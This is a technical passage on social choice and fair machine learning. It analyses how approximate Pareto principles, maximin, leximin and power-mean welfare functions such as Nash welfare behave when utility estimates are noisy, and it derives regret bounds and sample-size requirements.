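Now suppose the first player must choose the pair before the second player chooses the weights. If anyone prefers y to x, the second player can push G towards minus infinity by increasing that person's weight. The first player must therefore choose a pair for which nobody prefers y. The second player's best reply is to set all weights to zero, which leaves G = S(y) − S(x), the size of the planner's violation.

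Because G is linear in each player's choice and the set of lotteries is closed and bounded, the minimax theorem implies that the value of this game doesn't depend on who plays first. So the smallest possible range of the residual equals the worst violation. A limiting argument extends the ε/2 bound to infinite menus, but Nascimento's method doesn't appear to work for infinitely many people.

### How much a planner can deviate

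One of Nascimento's examples has three prizes and two people with opposite interests. Person 1's utility is the probability of getting the first prize, and person 2's is the probability of not getting it, so both are indifferent between the second and third prizes. The planner values the first prize at 0, the second at α and the third at 1, where 0 ≤ α < 1.

This planner violates Pareto indifference for every α, since it ranks the third prize above the second although everyone is indifferent between them. The worst violation is 1 − α. If α = 0.9, the planner's utility is within 0.05 of a weighted sum (0.9 times person 2's utility plus a constant). If α = 0, the violation is as large as the planner's whole utility range, and no weights give a useful approximation.

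The tolerance is measured in units of the planner's utility, so doubling S doubles ε. Rescaling an individual's utility does not change ε, because changing that person's weight cancels it out.

Allowing small violations can also permit rankings that the exact principle rules out. Philippe Mongin showed in 1998 that if people's beliefs about the probabilities of events and their tastes over outcomes vary enough, the exact semistrong principle forces the planner to adopt one person's beliefs and one person's tastes. Nascimento finds that if everyone's tastes are within ε/2 of person 1's, a planner can combine person 1's tastes with an average of everyone's beliefs and still satisfy the principle to within ε.

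### Why the strong principle is harder to approximate

The approximate strong principle also requires S(x) > S(y) − ε if nobody is worse off with x and somebody is better off. It differs from the approximate semistrong principle only in ruling out a violation of exactly ε in such cases. A planner who satisfies the approximate semistrong principle at ε = 0.01 therefore satisfies the approximate strong principle at ε = 0.0101.

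The approximate strong principle therefore protects individuals poorly. In an example from Nascimento, the planner adopts person 1's utility and ignores person 2. The exact strong principle fails because the planner is indifferent whenever person 1 is, even if person 2 is not. But the approximate version holds at every ε above zero. A weighted sum with a positive weight on person 2 lies close enough to S, but that weight may have to be as small as ε.

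Sometimes there is no positive weight. Nascimento shows this with one person and a quarter disc of options, the points (s, t) with s and t nonnegative and s² + t² ≤ 1. The person's utility is t, the planner's is −s, and ε = 1. The planner's utility runs from −1 to 0, so a violation of exactly 1 is possible only if x is the point (1, 0) and y has s = 0. But x gives the person a utility of 0, so the person can't be strictly better off with x than with y. The approximate strong principle therefore holds.

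If the person has a positive weight a, the residual is −s − a·t, which is 0 at (0, 0) and falls to −√(1 + a²) on the arc. Its range is √(1 + a²), which is more than 1 for every positive a (about 1.005 when a = 0.1), so only a weight of zero keeps the range within the tolerance.

The curved edge near (1, 0) causes the trouble. Suppose y is (0, 0) and x is the point on the arc with t = 0.01. The person gains 0.01 from x, and the planner loses about 0.99995, which is 0.00005 less than the tolerance. If the person has weight a, this difference must be at least a times the gain, so a can be at most 0.005. As x moves closer to (1, 0), the difference shrinks much faster than the gain, and the upper limit on a falls to zero.

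Nascimento's *sequential* version of the strong principle rules this out. It forbids any sequence of pairs in which one person gains from x while everyone else's losses and the remaining tolerance become negligible compared with that gain. This resembles proper efficiency, which limits the ratio of gains to losses for a single option. The sequential principle holds exactly when S is within ε/2 of a weighted sum with strictly positive weights. Testing it from a planner's choices would usually require infinitely many comparisons.

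Lotteries over a finite menu don't need the sequential condition, because the set of possible utilities has no curved edges. The ordinary approximate strong principle guarantees strictly positive weights, but they can be tiny. A developer who wants every group to count would do better to set a minimum weight directly.

### A bound for noisy estimates

In Nascimento's main results, the individual utilities are known and the planner deviates from unanimity. A system with noisy estimates may instead follow unanimity perfectly under the estimated utilities but violate it under the true ones. The following derivation applies his definition to that case.

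Suppose the system ranks lotteries by Ŝ(x) = Σ a_i û_i(x), with nonnegative weights. The error in a lottery's expected utility is an average of the errors in its outcomes, so it is at most η. If nobody is truly worse off with x than with y, then for each person

û_i(x) ≥ u_i(x) − η ≥ u_i(y) − η ≥ û_i(y) − 2η.

Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

Ŝ(x) ≥ Ŝ(y) − 2η Σ a_i.

The ranking therefore violates unanimity over the true utilities by at most 2η times the sum of the weights, or 2η if the weights sum to 1. No smaller bound works in general, because if everyone is indifferent between x and y, and every estimate is η too low for x and η too high for y, the violation is exactly 2η Σ a_i.

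If each group has its own maximum error η_i, the same argument gives a bound of 2 Σ a_i η_i. Poor data about a group with a small weight then has little effect on the bound, though it may matter a great deal to that group. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and A estimated at (0.51, 0.10), the system ranks A above B by 0.0019. That violation of the semistrong principle is well below the bound of 0.02, but it leaves the second group worse off by 0.80.

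If everyone truly gains at least 2η from x, no estimated gain is negative, so the system makes no mistake about the pair. Nascimento considers a condition of this kind, under which the planner must follow unanimity only if each person i gains at least some threshold t_i. For lotteries over a finite menu, he shows that S must then be a weighted sum plus a residual whose range is at most Σ a_i t_i. Setting every threshold to 2η gives the same bound as before. His result also covers systems that don't explicitly compute a weighted sum, as long as they value lotteries by expected utility and obey the semistrong principle on the estimates.

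The two kinds of deviation add up. If a system's utility is within ε/2 of a weighted sum of estimated utilities, it violates true unanimity by at most ε + 2η Σ a_i. In the four-option example, if the listed utilities were estimates with η = 0.01, the planner who looks only at the worse-off group could violate unanimity by at most 0.0133 + 0.0333, or about 0.047.

### Following everyone but one person

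Noise can also make a unanimous group look divided. If 100 people prefer x to y but the estimates reverse one person's ranking, the Pareto principle no longer applies to the estimates. Letting the system follow the other 99 relaxes how many people have to agree, rather than how large a violation may be, and can lead to cycles in which x ranks above y, y above z, and z above x.

Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, proves that even a very mild principle of this kind leads to cycles when the population can vary, as it does when a traffic or public health policy affects who is alive. His *minimal almost weak Pareto* principle applies to a single population size n. It ranks x above y if n − 1 people are strictly better off with x and the remaining person doesn't prefer y, either because they are at least as well off with x or because they don't exist in one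 of the two outcomes and so have no preference.

For three potential people, Sakamoto's proof uses six outcomes. A dash means that the person doesn't exist:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Outcome 1 is better than outcome 2 for persons 1 and 2, and person 3 doesn't exist in outcome 2. Each outcome beats the next in this way, and outcome 6 beats outcome 1 because persons 2 and 3 are better off and person 1 doesn't exist in outcome 6. The same construction works for any n above 1, with 2n outcomes. The philosopher Larry Temkin found a similar cycle in 1987, but only one person supported each step in his example, while everyone but one does here.

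A planner could break the cycle by assigning a value to not existing. Sakamoto objects that if this value is low, an enormous population whose lives are barely above that value can rank higher than a smaller, happy one.

The theorem has little bearing on a fixed group of stakeholders who can compare all the options. For them, minimal almost weak Pareto follows from the strong principle, and any sum with positive weights satisfies it without cycles. The theorem becomes relevant if some people can't compare certain options. Sakamoto constructs the same kind of cycle with people who can't say whether a career as a scholar is better than one as an artist. A system that ignores "can't compare" answers and follows everyone else could produce such a cycle.

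When noise flips someone's ranking, that person appears to object rather than to be absent. A rule that lets n − 1 of n people overrule the remaining person can produce cycles even in a fixed population, as Sakamoto also notes. For example, if three people's estimated rankings are (x, y, z), (y, z, x) and (z, x, y), then two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. With 100 people and 100 options, a cycle can have 99 people supporting each step.

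A weighted sum avoids this because it gives each option a single score, and ranking options by score can't produce a cycle. If only person i's estimates are wrong, the errors change the difference between two options' scores by at most 2η·a_i, so one flipped ranking has a limited effect.

The system can also follow everyone but one person without choosing weights, if it takes the size of the objection into account. It can overrule an objection of at most 2η, which noise could explain, when each of the other n − 1 people has an estimated gain of *more* than 2η. The sum of all estimated gains is then more than 2η(n − 1) − 2η, which is at least zero for any group of two or more. Every step raises the sum of the estimated utilities, so there can be no cycle. Without the requirement on gains, a cycle is still possible. In the three-person example, let each person's estimated utilities be 0.02,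 0.01 and 0, from best to worst. With η = 0.01, every objection is small enough to overrule, and the cycle remains.

With A estimated at (0.51, 0.10), this rule correctly ranks B above A, because group 2's estimated gain of 0.80 is far above 2η and group 1's apparent loss of 0.01 is small enough to be noise. But anyone the rule overrules may have a real objection, because an estimated loss of 2η can correspond to a true loss of up to 4η, or 0.04 in this example.

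## Maximin and leximin: protecting the worst-off under error

Unlike a weighted sum, maximin and leximin don't let gains to some people outweigh a loss to whoever is worst off. Maximin ranks options only by their lowest utility. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest utilities, then the third-lowest, and so on.

Both rules pick B in the running example, since the lowest utility is 0.10 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.20 for C. Both need the groups' utilities to be on a common scale. If a developer misaligns the two groups' scales by 0.10, η is 0.10 even if every utility difference within each group is exact.

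### Maximin loses at most 2η

If every estimate is within η of the truth, an option's lowest estimated utility is within η of its lowest true utility. The estimated minimum can't be more than η above the true one, because the estimate for the person who is truly worst off is at most η too high. It also can't be more than η below, because nobody's estimate is more than η too low. Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022), in *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, prove the same bound for the second-lowest utility, the third-lowest, and so on.

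In the worst case, the estimated minimum is η too low for the best option and η too high for the option that maximin picks. Maximin's regret is therefore at most 2η, however many people there are. The earlier choice between 0.50 and 0.519 for everyone shows that the factor of 2 is necessary here too.

Random errors also bias maximin against options that treat many groups equally, because such options have many chances to produce a low estimate. Suppose one option gives 100 groups 0.50 each, and another gives one group 0.49 and the other 99 groups 0.90. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest of the first option's 100 estimates is about 0.475 on average. Maximin then picks the second option roughly nine times in ten, although the worst-off group loses only 0.01 as a result.

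Maximin always picks an option that is weakly Pareto optimal according to the estimates, since an option that was better for everyone would have a higher minimum. It doesn't guarantee strong Pareto optimality, even with exact utilities. For example, maximin is indifferent between B, which is worth (0.50, 0.90), and a new option G, which is worth (0.50, 0.50), although B is better for group 2 and no worse for group 1.

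### Leximin's jump

Leximin breaks this tie in favour of B. Its choice is always strongly Pareto optimal for the input utilities, because raising someone's utility without lowering anyone else's gives a sorted list that leximin ranks higher.

Raising both of G's estimated utilities to 0.51 gives G the higher minimum, so leximin switches to G. If G has really improved, group 1 gains only 0.01 from the switch and group 2 loses 0.39. If the change is just estimation error, group 2 loses 0.40 and nobody gains. An estimate of 0.501 would also cause the switch, so leximin fails both the persistence test and the continuity test however small η is. Maximin also switches to G, but it already allowed G before the change.

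Leximin still has the same 2η bound on the lowest utility, because it always picks one of the maximin winners. There is no similar measure of regret for leximin as a whole. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) points out that no formula that gives each option a single number can reproduce the leximin ranking in every problem. Such a formula does exist if unequal utilities always differ by at least some fixed amount. A developer could create such a minimum difference by rounding the estimates, but a small error could still push an estimate over a rounding boundary.

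When there are finitely many mechanisms to choose from, noise also makes leximin almost indistinguishable from maximin. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) shows that the leximin choices in this setting are exactly those that are optimal under some ranked list of pessimistic beliefs, where each belief matters only if the earlier ones leave a tie. Noisy estimates rarely tie exactly, so leximin rarely compares second-lowest utilities.

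### Three conditions that cannot hold together

Any ranking that gives strict priority to the worse-off faces the same problem. *Hammond equity*, named after the economist Peter Hammond, covers changes that affect only two people. If the worse-off person gains, the better-off person loses and they don't change places, the new distribution must rank at least as high as the old one, however large the loss. Continuity requires that if u ranks at least as high as every vector in a sequence, it also ranks at least as high as the limit, and likewise for "at least as low". These two conditions conflict with the strong Pareto principle:

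1. By Hammond equity, (1 + δ, 2) ranks at least as high as (1, 10) for every δ between 0 and 1.
2. Let δ shrink to zero. By continuity, (1, 2) ranks at least as high as (1, 10).
3. By the strong Pareto principle, (1, 10) ranks above (1, 2).

Dividing everything by ten gives the same conflict on a scale from 0 to 1. Leximin violates continuity, and maximin violates the strong Pareto principle. The sum of utilities satisfies both but violates Hammond equity.

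Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies Hammond equity, the strong Pareto principle and anonymity, which means that it doesn't matter who gets which utility. *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) proves that maximin is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity, continuity, the weak Pareto principle and *weak Hammond equity*. Weak Hammond equity applies only if one person is worst off and all the others are equally well off, both before and after the change.

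Leximin's characterisation needs anonymity, because without it a planner could use leximin but settle the remaining ties, such as (1, 2) against (2, 1), in favour of person 1. Miyagishima (2010), in *A characterization of the maximin social ordering*, characterised maximin without anonymity, using only Hammond equity, continuity and the weak Pareto principle. Bosmans and Ooghe object that these axioms suffice only for rankings that can compare every pair of vectors. Their counterexample ranks u at least as high as v if the same person is worst off in both and does at least as well in u. But this ranking isn't transitive, because it puts (3, 4) above (2, 2) and (2, 2) above (10, 1) but can't compare (3, 4) with (10, 1).

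Transitivity forces (3, 4) to the top:

- (3, 4) beats (2.5, 2) by the weak Pareto principle.
- (2.5, 2) ranks at least as high as (11, 1.5) by Hammond equity.
- (11, 1.5) beats (10, 1) by the weak Pareto principle.

Similar steps work for any two vectors with different minimums, and continuity covers those with equal minimums. So Miyagishima's three conditions are enough, and the argument still works with weak Hammond equity.

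Hammond equity is a strong demand. In an example from Bosmans and Ooghe, it ranks (11, 11, 1000, 1000) at least as high as (10, 100, 1000, 1000), although one person gains 1 and another loses 89. The Gini measure even counts the first distribution as *more* unequal. But rejecting Hammond equity as an assumption doesn't necessarily avoid leximin. Sakamoto derives leximin from anonymity, the strong Pareto principle and two other conditions:

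- *Replication invariance*: copying the whole population doesn't change how two distributions compare.
- *Strong non-aggregation*: for any gain to one person, there is some smaller loss that any number of others should each accept to provide it, as long as they remain better off than that person.

The second condition may seem much easier to accept than Hammond equity, but together with the other conditions it leads to the same discontinuous rule.

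### Approximate versions of leximin

A natural way to relax leximin is to accept any option whose sorted utilities are each within ε of the leximin optimum's. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) show in *Lexicographically Fair Learning* that a nearly correct procedure can miss this target by a wide margin. They train models to minimise the highest error rate of any group, then the second-highest, and so on. In their example, one model has error rates of 50%, 50% and 0% on three groups, another has rates of 50.2%, 0% and 50%, and the developer can randomise between the two.

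The first model is the exact optimum. But suppose the developer slightly misestimates the lowest achievable worst-group error as 50.1%. An even mixture of the two models, with error rates of 50.1%, 25% and 25%, then looks acceptable and has the lowest second-highest error. Its third-highest error is 25%, compared with 0% for the first model. If the second model's error on the first group were closer to 50%, an even smaller mistake would be enough to cause this change.

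At each step, Diana and colleagues' own definition keeps the models that come within some slack of the best remaining value. The slack may vary between steps and models, but it can't exceed ε. A model qualifies if, for some choice of slacks, it comes within its slack plus another ε of the best remaining value at every step. In the example, both the first model and the mixture qualify. An easier version to compute uses the sum of the j highest error rates in step j, and the two versions are equivalent when ε = 0.

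For the second version, they prove a persistence result. Suppose every group's measured error rate is within η of its true rate for every model. A model that qualifies at ε on the data then qualifies in truth at

ε + 2ℓη,

where ℓ is the number of steps. A sum of ℓ error rates can be off by ℓη, and the definition compares two such sums. With one step, this is maximin's bound of 2η, but with ten groups and η = 0.01, the tolerance grows by 0.20.

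This guarantee is weaker than it seems because the definition allows negative slack. With G estimated at (0.51, 0.51), G is the exact leximin choice on the estimates, so by the theorem it qualifies under the true preferences at a tolerance of 0.04. It qualifies because a slack of −0.01 for B eliminates B in the first step, even though B's minimum is as high as G's.

Any definition of approximate leximin that passes the persistence test must allow group 2 to lose 0.40 for nothing. The test requires that the exact leximin choice on the estimates always be approximately leximin under the true preferences, with a tolerance that shrinks to zero along with η. For every η above zero, some estimates make G the exact leximin choice, so G must qualify as approximately leximin at every positive tolerance.

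Henzinger and colleagues start from the more intuitive property that if an alternative to the leximin choice raises one position in the sorted list, it must lower an earlier one. Their *ε-tradeoff* version applies this only to increases of more than ε. The exact leximin choice always qualifies, and with exact utilities the definition correctly excludes G at any tolerance below 0.40. But G qualifies on the estimates, so the definition doesn't survive error. In one of Henzinger and colleagues' examples, an error of only ε/50 lets an option qualify when it shouldn't.

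They also give a stricter test that works on noisy estimates. It requires any increase of more than ε − 2η to come with a loss of more than 2η at an earlier position. An option that passes this test on the estimates is guaranteed to satisfy the ε-tradeoff condition for the true values. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, B passes and G fails.

The trouble is that sometimes nothing passes. Let η = 0.01 and ε = 0.04, so that both thresholds are 0.02, and adapt an example from the same paper:

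| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.62 | Option 4 raises the minimum by 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.58 | Option 1 gives person 2 0.04 more and costs person 1 only 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.54 | Option 2 does the same |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.50 | Option 3 does the same |

A third definition by Henzinger and colleagues always selects at least one option from a finite menu. It uses a slack of exactly ε at every step. The first step keeps every option whose lowest utility is within ε of the best, the second keeps the remaining options whose second-lowest utility is within ε of the best, and so on. With η = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, both B and G survive the first step, and B wins the second.

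If ε = 2η, the true leximin choice always passes the first step, because its estimated minimum is at most 2η below the best. The final choice's lowest and second-lowest utilities are therefore each at most 4η below those of the true leximin choice. With two groups, these bounds cover both. With three or more, the true leximin choice can be eliminated in the second step, and there is no such bound on the third-lowest utility. This failure occurs in Diana and colleagues' example.

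Fixed slack can reject the exact leximin choice even without noise. With ε = 0.05, it selects (0, 1) over (0.01, 0.01), which Henzinger and colleagues consider an advantage if such small differences don't matter. It also shifts the jump without removing it. If B were worth (0.48, 0.90) and ε were 0.02, B would barely pass the first step, and an estimate of 0.479 would eliminate it and make G the winner.

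Most later work deals with computational error, where the utilities are known but finding the maximum is hard. Hartman and colleagues extend the ε-tradeoff definition to proportional errors. If a solver always reaches at least a fraction α of the maximum, their algorithm finds an option that is approximately leximin with a factor of α²/(1 − α + α²), regardless of the number of people. For α = 0.90, that is about 0.89. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximate solver for the *sum* of utilities to construct a lottery that is approximately leximin in expectation, with the same approximation factor as the solver. *Fairly Wired* (2025) applies the proportional approach to dividing electricity. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses exact leximin to choose between predictors that are equally good for the worst-off group.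 A better solver doesn't correct for η, because it optimises whatever estimates it receives.

### Do near-ties matter in practice?

Leximin's defenders can reply that it is discontinuous only near ties. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) argues that, for lexicographic preferences in general, discontinuity is a problem only if the available options differ only slightly on some attribute. For leximin, if one option's lowest utility exceeds every other option's by more than 2η, the estimates always lead to the right choice. In the running example, B leads by 0.30, so leximin chooses it for any η below 0.15.

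Leads of that size are less likely when there are many options. If 101 options have lowest utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best option leads by only 0.01, and any η above 0.005 can change the winner. If the developer can randomise between options, there is no lead, because shifting a tiny probability from the best option to another barely changes the lowest utility.

Optimisation also creates ties between people, since it often raises the lowest utility until somebody else is equally badly off. In an example from Hartman and colleagues, two people share one unit of utility, and leximin gives each of them 0.5. A common algorithm finds the highest achievable minimum, then fixes the utilities of those who can't get more without pushing someone else below that minimum. If the solver returns 0.49 instead of 0.5, either person could still get 0.51 while the other keeps 0.49, so the algorithm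 doesn't fix anyone's utility and may never stop.

But that kind of tie doesn't make the leximin *choice* unstable. Taking 0.01 from one person gives the other only 0.01, so the best division moves very little when the estimates change. In the choice between G and B, giving up an apparent 0.01 for the worse-off group gains the other group 0.39. Stability therefore depends on how lopsided the available trades are, as it did for proper efficiency.

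The same kind of bound applies to the second-lowest utility. Suppose that, on the estimates, switching from the leximin choice to any alternative raises the second-lowest utility by at most M times the amount it lowers the lowest. The true leximin choice has an estimated minimum at most 2η below the selected option's, so its estimated second-lowest utility is at most 2ηM higher. Its true second-lowest utility is therefore at most 2η(1 + M) higher. With η = 0.01, the bound is 0.04 for one-for-one trades (M = 1). For G, where M is 39, the bound is 0.80, so a developer should reconsider B before choosing G.

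## Utilitarian, Nash and other power-mean welfare functions

The utilitarian average and the minimum both have a regret of at most 2η, but some of the standard compromises between them are much less stable. These compromises are the power means, a family of formulas that moves from the average to the minimum as a parameter p falls. Nash welfare, the weighted geometric mean, is the least stable because a tiny change to a utility near zero can cause a far larger change in the mean.

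### The formula and its axioms

With positive weights w_i that sum to 1, the power mean of the utilities is

M_p(u) = (Σ w_i u_i^p)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the average. As p approaches 0 it converges to Nash welfare, the product of all the u_i^(w_i), and as p goes to minus infinity it converges to the minimum. If p is zero or negative and any group has a utility of 0, the power mean is 0. With equal weights, the running example gives:

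| p | A = (0.50, 0.10) | B = (0.50, 0.90) | C = (0.20, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 0 (Nash) | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

B wins at every p. The lower p is, the more the worse-off group counts.

Cousins (2023), in *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, derives the family from these conditions:

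- *Strict monotonicity*: if everyone's utility is above zero, raising anyone's utility raises welfare.
- *Continuity*: small changes in utility never make welfare jump.
- *Symmetry and decomposability*: the names of the groups don't matter, and splitting a group into two parts with the same utility and the same total weight changes nothing.
- *Independence of unconcerned agents*: if a group is equally well off under two options, its level of utility has no effect on which option ranks higher.
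- *Scale*: doubling every utility doubles welfare, and if every utility is 1, welfare is 1.

Any formula that meets these conditions is a power mean for some finite p. To get p ≤ 1, Cousins adds a weak transfer principle. This principle requires that, whenever the best-off and worst-off groups differ, some transfer from the best-off to the worst-off that preserves the weighted total leaves welfare at least as high. The minimum is only a limit of the family, since it ignores gains to anyone who isn't worst off.

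### How far an error can move welfare

The effect of a small error depends on the slope of the power mean in each group's utility, which is

w_i · (M_p / u_i)^(1−p).

Let u_i fall to zero while every other group stays above zero. What happens to the slope depends on p:

- At p = 1, the slope is always w_i.
- For p between 0 and 1, M_p stays positive because the other groups still count. The ratio M_p/u_i therefore grows without limit, and so does the slope.
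- At p = 0, M_p does fall to zero, but only in proportion to u_i^(w_i), which is slower than u_i itself. The slope still grows without limit.
- For p below 0, M_p falls in proportion to u_i, and the slope levels off at w_i^(−1/|p|).

So the average and the power means with negative p are Lipschitz continuous, while those with 0 ≤ p < 1 are only Hölder continuous. The second column below gives the bounds Cousins proves, where w_min is the smallest weight and utilities run from 0 to 1. The third column gives their values for w_min = 0.1 and η = 0.01. The last column gives the actual change in welfare if the utility of a group with weight 0.1 goes from 0 to 0.01 while everyone else's is 1.

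| p | Largest possible error in welfare | Bound in the example | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | η | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1/2 | η^p / p | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| 0 | η^(w_min) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| −1 | w_min^(−1/\|p\|) · η | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The formula in each row also applies to the other values of p in the same range. On a scale from 0 to r, the bound for p between 0 and 1 is multiplied by r^(1−p), and the Nash bound by r^(1−w_min).

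When p is between 0 and 1, an error of η changes each u_i^p, and therefore their weighted average, by at most η^p. Raising that average to the power 1/p multiplies the change by at most 1/p, which gives the bound.

Cousins also states the bound η^(w_min) for every p up to 1, but it fails when p is positive and smaller than w_min, though the bound η^p/p still holds. With p = 1/4 and two equally weighted groups, changing the utilities from (0, 1) to (0.0001, 1) raises welfare from 0.0625 to about 0.0915. This increase of about 0.029 exceeds the stated bound of 0.01.

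Nash welfare is most sensitive to the groups with the smallest weights. It is zero whenever any group's utility is zero, however little that group weighs. If the weight is small, welfare stays high until the group's utility is very close to zero and then collapses. At a weight of 0.01, a fall in the group's utility from 0.01 to 0 would reduce Nash welfare from about 0.95 to 0.

A negative p can be nearly as bad if it is close to zero. With w_min = 0.1, the constant that multiplies η is about 1.26 at p = −10, 10 at p = −1, 100 at p = −1/2 and ten billion at p = −0.1. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) extends the continuity results to systems with uncertain weights that guard against the worst case in a set of possible weights.

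### Regret and sample size

If an error of η changes welfare by at most λη^α, the option with the highest estimated welfare has a regret of at most 2λη^α. The same factor of two applies to the average.

For Nash welfare with a smallest weight of 0.1 and η = 0.01, this bound is 1.26, which guarantees nothing. The true regret can also be large. Suppose one option gives two groups utilities of (0.02, 1) and another gives them (0, 1), with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If both estimates are (0.01, 1), the system may pick the second option, whose Nash welfare is 0 instead of 0.68. Yet the first group loses only 0.02 and the second loses nothing, so a large regret in Nash welfare doesn't necessarily mean that anybody has lost much.

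We can invert the continuity bound to find how much data a welfare function needs. Cousins shows that estimating welfare to within ε requires estimating utilities to within (ε/λ)^(1/α). For two groups, one option, a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality then gives about 220 scores per group for the average. With w_min = 0.1, it gives about 22,000 at p = −1 and 350,000 at p = 1/2. Nash welfare requires utilities accurate to within 0.1^10, which by this method takes about 2 × 10^20 scores per group.

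That last number is too pessimistic, because the scores of a group whose mean is almost zero can't be as widely spread as Hoeffding's inequality allows. But an argument from Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, shows that no method can avoid an enormous sample:

1. All scores are 0 or 1. A group with a weight of 0.9 always gives 1, and a group with a weight of 0.1 gives 1 with probability q. Nash welfare is then q^0.1.
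2. If q = 0, welfare is 0. If q is 0.2^10, about one in ten million, welfare is 0.2.
3. A sample that contains only zeros from the second group is compatible with both cases, and no estimate is closer than 0.1 to both 0 and 0.2.
4. When q is 0.2^10, the chance of seeing only zeros in n scores is (1 − q)^n. It stays above 5% until n reaches about 29 million.

Putting the sample means into the Nash formula does even worse. If all the scores from the second group are zero, the formula gives a welfare of 0, which is off by more than 0.1 when q is just above 0.1^10. This method therefore needs about 30 billion scores.

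For a group of weight w, a tolerance of ε and a failure probability of δ, Cousins gives a lower bound of ln(1/δ)/(2ε)^(1/w) on the number of scores needed. The last inequalities in the derivation run the wrong way, so the formula is best treated as an order of magnitude for small ε. It still shows how strongly the requirement depends on the group's weight. With two equal weights and ε = 0.1, the formula gives only about 75 scores, but at a weight of 0.1, halving the tolerance multiplies the requirement by 1,024.

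The same exponent appears when a system learns while it acts. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) studies a system that picks one action per round and observes each of N people's utility from it. After T rounds, the best achievable regret per round in Nash welfare shrinks only as T^(−1/N), ignoring logarithms and the number of actions. With ten people, cutting that regret to a tenth takes ten billion times as many rounds. In the paper's hard case, all but one of the people get a utility of 1 from every action. The remaining person gets a tiny utility from one action and nothing from the rest, and T rounds are too few to find that action.

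Cousins finds that one guarantee can cover a range of welfare functions, with a sample size that grows only polynomially, if p stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and no group's weight falls below a fixed fraction of an equal share. Without these conditions, 1/|p| or 1/w_min can appear in an exponent.

### Simulations

Cousins simulated a slot machine with one arm, where each pull gave one noisy utility score for each of two groups. The majority had a weight of 2/3 and a true utility of 0.999, and the minority had a weight of 1/3 and a true utility of 0.001. Each score had a random error of up to 0.5 in either direction. In 5,000 trials of 100 pulls each, the welfare estimates varied very widely when p was near 0 and varied less as p moved away from 0. At p = 0, they varied more as the minority's utility or weight approached zero.

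In a rough calculation, the average of 100 such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.029. True Nash welfare is about 0.10, but the estimate rises to about 0.31 if the minority's average is one standard deviation too high. By contrast, the utilitarian average is about 0.67, with a standard deviation of only 0.02.

The setup is a harsh test of Nash welfare because the noise in the minority's average is almost thirty times the utility being measured. That average would be negative in nearly half of all trials, and Nash welfare is meaningless for negative values unless the system replaces them with zero. Cousins repeated the experiment with scores between 0 and 1, which avoids negative averages and makes the noise much smaller near zero, and the results were largely similar.

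More data eventually helps because the true utility is not exactly zero. At a utility of 0.001, the slope of Nash welfare is about 33, so utility errors well below 0.001 produce welfare errors about 33 times as large. Reducing the standard deviation of the minority's average to 0.0001 would take about 8.3 million pulls.

Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested many values of p in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, using a game in which three players choose among shared facilities. They generated 100 versions of the game, each with errors of at most 0.02 in the utilities, and recorded each version's largest welfare error across all combinations of strategies. For p above 1, these errors averaged at most 0.02, as the theory requires. The average was also fairly small for p below −1, but it could become very large for p between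 −1 and 1.

### Pareto strength against stability

Strict monotonicity, as stated above, applies only when everyone's utility is above zero. Cousins also considers a stronger axiom, *strict monotonicity at zero*, which requires every gain to raise welfare even if some group has zero utility. It holds only for p > 0. When p ≤ 0, a single group at zero keeps welfare at zero whatever happens to the others, which Cousins calls a form of "minority rule". For example, Nash welfare is zero for both (0, 1) and (0, 0.1), so an option that maximises it need not be strongly Pareto optimal, even when utilities are known exactly.

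Noisy estimates can lead Nash welfare to choose an option that is worse for one group and no better for the other. Suppose group 1 gets 0.01 from both of two options, H and J, while group 2 gets 1.00 from H and 0.10 from J. If each estimate can be off by up to η = 0.01, the estimates could be (0, 1.00) for H and (0.02, 0.10) for J. Nash welfare then picks J, as does every power mean with p below 0, so group 2 loses 0.90 and group 1 gains nothing. This can happen however small η is, if group 1's true utility equals η.

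The harmonic mean has little regret in this example because its true value is 0.020 for H and 0.018 for J. Lipschitz continuity limits the loss of welfare as measured by the formula, and when p is below 0 and group 1's utility is close to zero, the formula gives almost no weight to group 2's utility.

A power-mean welfare function is strictly monotonic at zero only if p > 0, and it is not Lipschitz continuous when 0 ≤ p < 1. The utilitarian average (p = 1) is therefore the only welfare function in this family with both properties.

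Values between 0 and 1 still give a weaker guarantee. For such p, maximising M_p is the same as maximising Σ w_i u_i^p. Errors change this sum by at most η^p for each option, so no alternative truly beats the chosen option by more than 2η^p. If a switch would hurt nobody and give group j a gain of g, the sum would rise by at least w_j·p·g, because the slope of u^p is at least p between 0 and 1. Therefore

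g ≤ 2η^p / (p·w_j).

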